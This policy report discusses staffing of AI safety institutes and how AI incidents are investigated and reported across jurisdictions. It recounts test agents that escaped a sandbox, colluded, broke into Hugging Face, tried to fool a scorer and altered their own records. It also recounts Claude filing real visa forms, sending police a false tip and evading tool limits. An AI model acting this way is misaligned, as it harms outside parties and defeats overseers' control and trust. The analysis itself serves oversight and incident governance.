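A fair criticism of these recruitment schemes is that allies are competing for the same people. If Canada hires a safety researcher from London, the alliance has no more experts than before and has paid for the move. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so losing five of them to Anthropic would hurt the office far more than it would help the company.

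Evidence from American visa policy partly supports this view. CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* reports that companies hire 0.4 to 0.9 employees abroad for every visa the United States rejects, so much of the work moves to another country instead of disappearing. At the lower end of that range, however, more than half of the jobs are not replaced abroad. These figures cover skilled workers in general, and a specialised safety team may be harder to rebuild elsewhere than an ordinary software office.

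Experts bring methods and relationships with them. Someone who had worked in two of the three laboratories in the Network's first joint test might have spotted on the first day why the laboratories' maths scores differed. Trust is harder to measure but probably matters more, because an official is more likely to pass on an early, uncertain warning to a former colleague than to a general email address.

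This reply is convincing for secondments, because the person returns and both sides gain. It is weaker for permanent recruitment, where the old employer may gain a useful contact but loses a tester. It hardly applies when someone leaves a government for a developer, because confidentiality agreements limit what that person and their former colleagues can tell each other. Allies that want more experts in total have to train people and then employ them, and at present there are too few jobs for those already trained.

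### Which experts are scarce now

AI systems now write much of the code for research and can run many experiments with little supervision. A test that once took three engineers a month may now take one engineer a week. This makes people who can decide what to test and notice when a result is wrong more valuable than they were in 2023, and junior researchers who mainly write code less valuable.

According to IFP, an evaluator has to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, got there by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An AI system can read those pages in minutes, but automated judges often disagreed with human reviewers in the Network's 2025 exercises. Although newer judges are probably better, an institute still needs people who can tell when to overrule them, especially if the judge comes from the same company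 as the model it is judging.

Experts who combine AI with another field are even scarcer. A government that wants to know whether a model could help make a pathogen needs a biologist who understands laboratory work, holds a security clearance and can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. More computing power doesn't speed up the background check for that clearance, and an AI system can't take responsibility for advising a minister to oppose a model's release or persuade a sceptical counterpart in Washington that the advice is sound.

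People have usually learned this kind of judgement by doing the routine work that AI systems are taking over. If institutes stop hiring beginners because software is cheaper, they will run short of experienced testers in a few years. One remedy is to hire some of the thousands of recent fellows to check the AI systems' work, first on public models and then, once their clearances are granted, on unreleased ones. A two-year vetting process is much less of a problem if it starts on a researcher's first day.

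## Investigating an AI incident

Governments also need experienced testers when something goes wrong. To learn from an incident, investigators preserve the records, reconstruct what happened, find the causes, recommend changes and, some months later, check that the changes were made.

The first step is to preserve records, which is urgent because companies routinely delete or overwrite logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping technical logs of what an agent did and which permissions it had. It also recommends recording who approved the system, which safeguards it should have had and how a warning should have reached someone with the authority to act. Software can log an agent's actions automatically, but people have to write the rest down. Logs can also miss an incident altogether. In one study of generative AI cloud services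 that the paper cites, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest.

### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues define single-incident analysis as reconstructing one event and identifying the technical, organisational and contextual factors that led to it. Cross-incident analysis looks for patterns in a collection of events, such as a recurring cause. If a hospital's AI agent deletes patient records, a single-incident analysis might find that someone gave the agent more permissions than it needed. A cross-incident analysis might then show whether excessive permissions caused most such deletions or only that one.

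Analysts can do little more than count harms if incident reports don't describe causes. Reports also need to use the same categories of causes. The paper describes one framework that divides the causes of agent incidents into features of the system (such as its training data), features of its surroundings (such as the tools it could use) and mistakes in the agent's reasoning (such as misreading a request).

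Sidhu and colleagues also ask when an incident begins and ends. Whoever sets these dates decides which evidence an investigator sees.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI's request. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

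The worst of the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The companies learned that they were investigating the same incident only by sharing what they had found.

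### A short cause tree

A cause tree starts with the harm and keeps asking why it happened. This one uses facts from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August:

- Agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody stopped them in time.
  - The agents looked for ways around the test.
    - No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks.
    - Training had sometimes rewarded similar workarounds.
  - The agents could get out.
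    - A shared software service had flaws that nobody had found.
    - The test ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products.
  - OpenAI let the testing continue.
    - On 27 June staff looked into an alert about agents' activity and advised that the test need not stop.
    - On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. They made repairs, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and testing resumed on 7 July.

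The break-in required all three main branches, so fixing any one of them might have prevented it or cut it short. The evidence for the first branch is unusually good. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Rerunning the test without the unsolved tasks would provide even better evidence.

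Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the last branch, which is probably the most useful for other companies because it depends least on the details of OpenAI's software. A thorough investigator would also ask why the staff on call in June thought the test could continue. They may have lacked the authority to stop it, which would call for a change in the rules. Or nobody may have told them that messages between agents were a danger sign, which would call for training.

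### Three investigators and six days

METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there. They took no fee, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what this selection might miss, OpenAI ran a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning. The investigators also had the contents of the agents' main message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board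 at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on the company to find it.

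The terms listed seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, their attempts at concealment, their collaboration and whether the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had responded and planned to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out similar behaviour in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore examine parts of the cause tree's first two branches but none of the third.

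OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited that report to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They had secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report.

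### AI agents as assistant investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and these produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

The assistants made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the assistants had lied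 but could not rule it out.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treats the inquiry as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to control AI. That seems too harsh, since the investigators could not have covered so much material in the time without AI. But they should have had a second model from another company read at least a sample of the same transcripts. That model might also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones.

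### Two accounts of the same attack

METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, and METR's team had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | May to late July |
| Why the agents attacked | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it | To find the answers |
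| Did agents alter the records? | Yes, in small ways, in about 7% of transcripts | No effect on the logs its graders and monitors see |
| Missed warnings and planned fixes | Not examined | Described |

The disagreement about motive affects what OpenAI should change. If the agents wanted the answers, protecting them better would help. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They thought the scorer would also check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool that check, which OpenAI had never switched on. On this account, hiding the answers would have achieved little, but removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report them as impossible, might have prevented the attack.

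The disagreement between METR and OpenAI about the records is more worrying. METR found at least 96 transcripts with signs of false entries, which all appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, but the terms did not allow METR to check OpenAI's claims. Future investigators will need a copy of the records that the agents under investigation cannot access.

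Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's report on the attack is complete. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Hugging Face had published its report on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems, and Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's. An investigator with access to both companies could have combined all this evidence into one account.

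### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics argued that no inquiry on these terms could be truly independent. The news site Common Dreams quoted two of them, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which AI policy, safety and research leaders asked for an independent investigation.

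METR's investigators acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They point out that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked, and they call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI describes the review as independent and says it limited the extracts to protect its intellectual property.

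The inquiry's account of what the agents did deserves a good deal of trust, because the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and were frank about the limits of their evidence. The public has mainly the company's word about whether its managers acted reasonably and whether its fixes will work. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but some of these advisers were working for its lawyers.

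METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published a day before agreeing terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, under the proposal, companies would log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

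| METR's proposal | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for earlier examples | Outside the terms |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the terms |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

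METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This experiment could show whether training caused the behaviour, but it would be expensive and would require the developer to reveal closely guarded information.

Voluntary terms also vary by company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which did not concern an incident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

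### How aviation investigates

Civil aviation settled many of these questions decades ago in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international flight. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can examine the evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries may send an expert with more limited rights. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. A country that receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days, explaining what it has done or why it will not act.

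Countries that investigate an air accident together under international rules can still disagree about the findings. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the inquiry, American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft, and French specialists read the flight recorders. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the American and French agencies published objections that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Other countries could compare the arguments because all three agencies had seen the evidence.

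Aviation investigators also withhold some evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes files of evidence from its inquiries but not cockpit recordings. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that people used AI to reconstruct approximate audio from published images of the sound from a UPS crash, and that the agency temporarily took down its files on every crash. A developer could worry that a few pages of an agent's reasoning would reveal how it trains its models, so some redaction is reasonable. But OpenAI decided what to withhold from an inquiry into itself, which is different from an investigator like the NTSB deciding what to publish from its own files.

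Aviation's rules fit AI imperfectly, mainly because a crash has an obvious location and an AI incident may not.

| Country's role in aviation | Its right | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the accident | Leads | The victim's country, or the country where the servers stand |
| Registry | Takes part, and leads if the crash is outside any country's territory | None, since countries don't register models as they do aircraft |
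| Operator | Takes part | The country of whoever was running the agent |
| Design and manufacture | Takes part | The developer's country |

### When three countries are involved

Suppose an American developer's AI agent, running in a Canadian data centre, shuts down the computers of a hospital in Japan. Japan has the patients and the damaged machines, Canada has the cloud provider's logs, and the developer in the United States has the agent's reasoning and training history. No agreement gives any of these countries a right to lead a safety investigation or to take part in another's. The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed only to explore a mechanism for serious incidents, and the United States did not sign.

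The Medicare breach of June 2026 raised the same problem, but involved two countries. Under aviation-style rules, Australia would have led the inquiry and American investigators would have taken part. But the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September.

Criminal law offers a partial substitute. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Japan, Canada and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which lets one country ask another to order the quick preservation of computer data. This would help with the first step of an investigation. But criminal investigators look for an offender, and there may not be one if nobody intended the attack. They also tend to keep evidence secret for a trial, even though other hospitals need to know about the flaw straight away.

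The victim's country is the best choice to lead the investigation by default, because it has the strongest reason to find out what happened and the least interest in protecting the developer. The developer's country would have to make the company preserve its records and open them to the investigators, and the cloud provider's country would have to make the provider do the same with its logs. Without those duties, a victim's country such as Japan would have the right to lead an investigation but little evidence to examine. The United States would find this arrangement hard to accept, because it has no federal agency with such powers over AI incidents and the White House has shown that it wants to control which foreigners see American models first.

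The OpenAI inquiry suggests a way to reduce that concern. Three outsiders had access to about 1,300 unedited transcripts at the company's offices and analysed them mostly with AI agents, but OpenAI still controlled what became public. Japanese investigators could work the same way, but an American and a Japanese official would need to decide on redactions together, and the company could object. Both governments would have to agree on this before an incident, because agents can produce tens of thousands of messages in a few days and the developer may start deleting, repairing and rebuilding systems as soon as it notices the incident.

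If one faulty model damaged hospitals in a dozen countries at once and each country investigated separately, they would all ask the developer for the same records. The countries would do better to choose one of themselves to lead a single investigation and let the others send representatives. The developer's country would be the convenient choice because it is closest to the evidence, but it may also have the most to lose from the findings. If it leads, any other country's representative should at least have the right to publish a dissent.

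## When a company must report an incident

An outside investigation can begin only after someone outside the company learns of an incident, and in 2026 this usually depended on the company. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told the Australian government, by emailing a general public inbox. They describe a similar delay at Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

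Reporting rules take some of this choice away from companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the general case for such rules in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies would miss some serious harms, and that reports from actual use would help show which existing regulators could act and where nobody has the authority to.

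### What triggers a report

The EU AI Act has one definition of a "serious incident", which covers both high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and the largest general-purpose models. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
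- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 has a narrower list of "critical safety incidents":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
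- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception of this kind doesn't count as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California.

Nearly all these triggers require harm. If an agent escapes from a test and staff catch it before it hurts anyone, the company usually doesn't have to report it, even though the next agent to escape the same way might shut down a hospital. Only California's deception clause covers behaviour that has not yet caused harm. OpenAI's agents may have come close to triggering that clause in July, when some of them altered records of their own actions, but OpenAI could argue that such small experiments did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude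 that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

### Who must report, and how quickly

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report | Penalty for not reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to the authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Set by each country | Planned for August 2026, but the Commission proposed delays, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring |
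| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider, to the EU AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Up to $1 million, for large developers only | January 2026 |
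| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| US federal demand | All AI companies, to the federal government | Immediately | None stated | Announced in October 2026, but not a law |

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California also gives the company 24 hours to tell the police or another authority that can respond.

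The Code of Practice replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the companies that signed it. They have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. After that, they must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code also requires much more information than California does. Signatories must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and their own response, and analyse the root cause. California requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Such a report can alert state officials, but it rarely contains enough detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake.

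It can also be hard to tell who should report. Suppose a start-up builds a hospital assistant on OpenAI's model, and the assistant gives a dangerous dose. The start-up may have to report on its product and OpenAI on its model, but OpenAI might never hear of the case unless the hospital or the start-up passes it on. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the work still to do.

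### How the federal demand arose

In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

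In July another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on 8 October and published a wider account the next day. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes how Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

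The Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm, and it called this "not optional" (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). Aydogan notes that the statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force also cited no new law, and seven weeks later Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

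A government can put pressure on companies without a law. The four leaders of the task force warned the following week that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, and every large developer wants to stay on good terms with the White House. But the statement left unclear which incidents count and whom to call. Companies that want to comply need to know both, and others can use the gaps to delay.

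The task force began to fill these gaps at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

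### A definition based on control

On 16 October three federal agencies published a much more careful document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

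Its most useful part is the definition of a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

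An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page does not cause a control incident under this definition, because somebody told it to misbehave. A company whose agent was tricked needs better defences against attackers, whereas one whose agent misbehaved on its own may need to change the agent's training or reduce its permissions. Either kind of event can hurt outsiders, so a reporting rule that used only this definition would miss many harmful events.

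The agencies have not worked out how to score severity. Until they do, companies will decide for themselves which uninstructed actions are "significant". Anthropic could reasonably argue that using a link shortener is not significant but that sending false tips to the police is.

### Anthropic's case under the four regimes

The visa applications and the false tip would have triggered a report under only one of the four regimes, and that one is not a law.

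| Regime | Would Anthropic have had to report? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not for the visa forms or the tip, but arguably for running commands on a server | Five days after learning of Claude's involvement, under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | No, since there was no death, injury or catastrophic risk | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons, and the law was not yet in force | – |
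| US federal demand | Yes, as worded, if it had existed at the time | Immediately |

In the EU, the high-risk rules would not apply because Anthropic was testing a general-purpose model, not selling a product for a listed use. The rules for general-purpose models would apply only if the results were serious, and 20 unprocessed forms caused no serious harm to anybody's health, property or rights. The server case is harder to classify because the European Commission's guidance counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding and Anthropic described the effects as minimal. Anthropic could also argue against reporting to the EU because the events took place largely on American websites.

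A slightly different outcome would have changed the answers, even if Claude had behaved in exactly the same way. If the false tip had gone to the police in Lyon and they had arrested an innocent man because of it, Anthropic might have had to report the incident to the EU AI Office within 15 days, because it could have led to a breach of the man's fundamental rights. Anthropic still would not have had to report it to California, because an arrest is not a bodily injury.

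The federal demand has no such gap, but "immediately" still depends on when the company notices the incident. Anthropic didn't detect a tip sent in July until late September, so even a strict deadline would have informed the police only several days earlier. A 72-hour rule works well for a company that monitors its agents closely. For other companies, regulators also need to know how long detection took, so every report should give the dates of the event, its discovery and the first warning to the people affected.

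### The Hugging Face report and the role of luck

OpenAI told the EU AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report even in this case. The main reason for doubt, as Fischer and Presta explain, is that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property.

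Luck affects whether a company must report an incident, because the legal duty depends on the incident's results. The agents happened to break into another company, which noticed the intrusion and announced it. If they had spent the same days moving through OpenAI's own systems, the loss of control would have been just as alarming, but without an outside victim the case for calling it a serious incident would have been much weaker.

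The other gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the reporting duty may therefore not apply at all to a model under internal test. This could matter a great deal in the Hugging Face case, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Legislators pictured a laboratory prototype that could not affect anyone until its launch, so the exclusion made sense, but it makes much less sense for an agent that can reach the internet during a test.

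The Code, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, so if the incident qualified, the report was due by 25 July. But a signatory can still argue that an incident was not serious enough for the deadline to apply.

Another case from 2026 shows how much discretion remains over reporting. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

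However, the AI Office can request information without waiting for a formal report. It has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after judging what they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, lists security, external evaluation and model monitoring among the subjects. The AI Office can only make such requests about incidents it has already heard about.

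The simplest fix would be to add a reporting trigger based on control. The EU could require a report whenever an agent acts outside its permitted environment and reaches someone else's computers, regardless of whether the model is on the market or how serious the harm is. The American agencies' definition would be a good starting point, although European legislators might be reluctant to adopt it.

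### The OECD's common form

Even if governments never agree on what triggers a report, they could ask for the same information. The OECD's February 2025 paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* proposed a form for this. The form has 29 fields in eight groups, and only seven are compulsory, so a person who knows little about the technology can still file a report. Here is roughly how it would work for the visa applications.

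| Group of fields | What it records | Entry for the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date and similar basics | A test agent submitted 20 real visa applications in May and August 2026 |
| Harm details | Type of harm, its severity and its extent | No known harm beyond the false applications |
| People and planet | Who was affected, and which of the OECD's AI principles are relevant | The State Department; security and safety |
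| Economic context | The sector in which the system was used | Public administration |
| Data and input | The data behind the system and what went into it | A practice form that did not load |
| AI model | The kind of model | A Claude language model under test |
| Task and output | The task, the degree of automation and the result | Fill in a practice form; the agent acted by itself and submitted a real one |
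| Other information | Anything else that helps | Anthropic notified the department on 8 October |

The OECD's definition of an incident resembles the EU's, except that the harm doesn't have to be serious. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Someone could therefore record the visa case as a hazard without first deciding whether it met a legal threshold.

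The form is better for counting incidents than for explaining them. An analyst could use it to find every case in public administration, or every case involving a highly automated system. However, none of its eight groups is devoted to causes. The most valuable facts about the visa case are that the model had live internet access and that nothing stopped it from submitting a form on a government website, and both would end up in the general description. Allies could use the OECD's fields for the first notice and the Code's longer list for the follow-up.

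### Safe harbours

Hoefer points out that a candid report on the causes of an incident may reveal what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. This helps other companies prevent a repeat, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company that wrote the report, so its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects those who report a failure from some of the legal consequences of reporting it. In mid-November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force recommended that federal agencies adopt one by limiting regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials argued that older enforcement standards might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

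This account relies on an administration official whom Emergent does not name, and it omits several details a company would need. The most important is whether protection for a reported incident continues after the policy ends. A company that reports in month 11 gains little if an agency can open a case about the same incident in month 13.

Emergent describes the recommendation as a reversal of October's threats. The two are probably better seen as parts of one policy, since a government can demand reports and still be lenient with the companies that file them. But agencies should not forgive everything. If a company knew for months that its agents were attacking hospitals, a late report should not protect it from a penalty for those months.

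The recommendation could protect companies only from federal regulators. California's attorney general could still fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, the EU AI Office could still open a case, and a victim could still sue. An American developer that sent a frank report to the federal government would have to assume that lawyers for any of these parties might read it. SB 53 protects incident reports from public disclosure by exempting them from California's public records law, but the state's enforcers can still see them.

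The White House went further on 7 December, when it told regulators to immediately review their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to encourage companies to share cybersecurity information voluntarily (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The instruction covers cybersecurity in general. An agency could use the review to write a safe harbour for AI incidents, but the quoted instruction does not require it to.

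### What aviation learned about voluntary reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

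The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA's program is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the details that could identify anyone, return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, and add the rest to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent danger, they alert the people who can fix it. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

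Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence against them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will also waive the fine or suspension, on these conditions:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime and no accident, and did not show that the person was unfit for the job
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
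- the person sent the report within ten days

The FAA can still put the violation on record, so the immunity is quite narrow, but it has been enough to produce a very large number of reports. It also encourages people to report quickly, which a general promise of leniency does not.

NASA warns users of its aviation safety reports that the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The same would be true of voluntary reports about AI. If Anthropic reported 40 incidents and a rival reported two, it would not follow that Anthropic's models were 20 times as dangerous.

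Some features of the aviation system would not transfer easily to AI. American aviation has hundreds of thousands of possible reporters, so a report without names is usually anonymous. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and anyone who follows the news could work out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Pilots also report for themselves, whereas an AI engineer would often need company logs to describe an incident fully and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A system for AI would need to protect employees as well as their employers, and it might have to share only general lessons from the most recognisable cases.

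### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that a legal duty makes companies defensive. If a fine depends on whether an incident was "serious", a company will pay lawyers to show that it was not. Companies afraid of missing a serious incident may also send officials thousands of trivial reports. And in 2026 companies disclosed a good deal that no law clearly required, including OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's account of the visa forms.

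But both companies chose when to disclose. Australia's government and the Philadelphia police heard late about the cases involving them, and a voluntary system gives victims no right to a faster warning. Voluntary reporting also works worst for the companies that most need watching, because a developer with weak monitoring will detect little to report and a dishonest one will report nothing.

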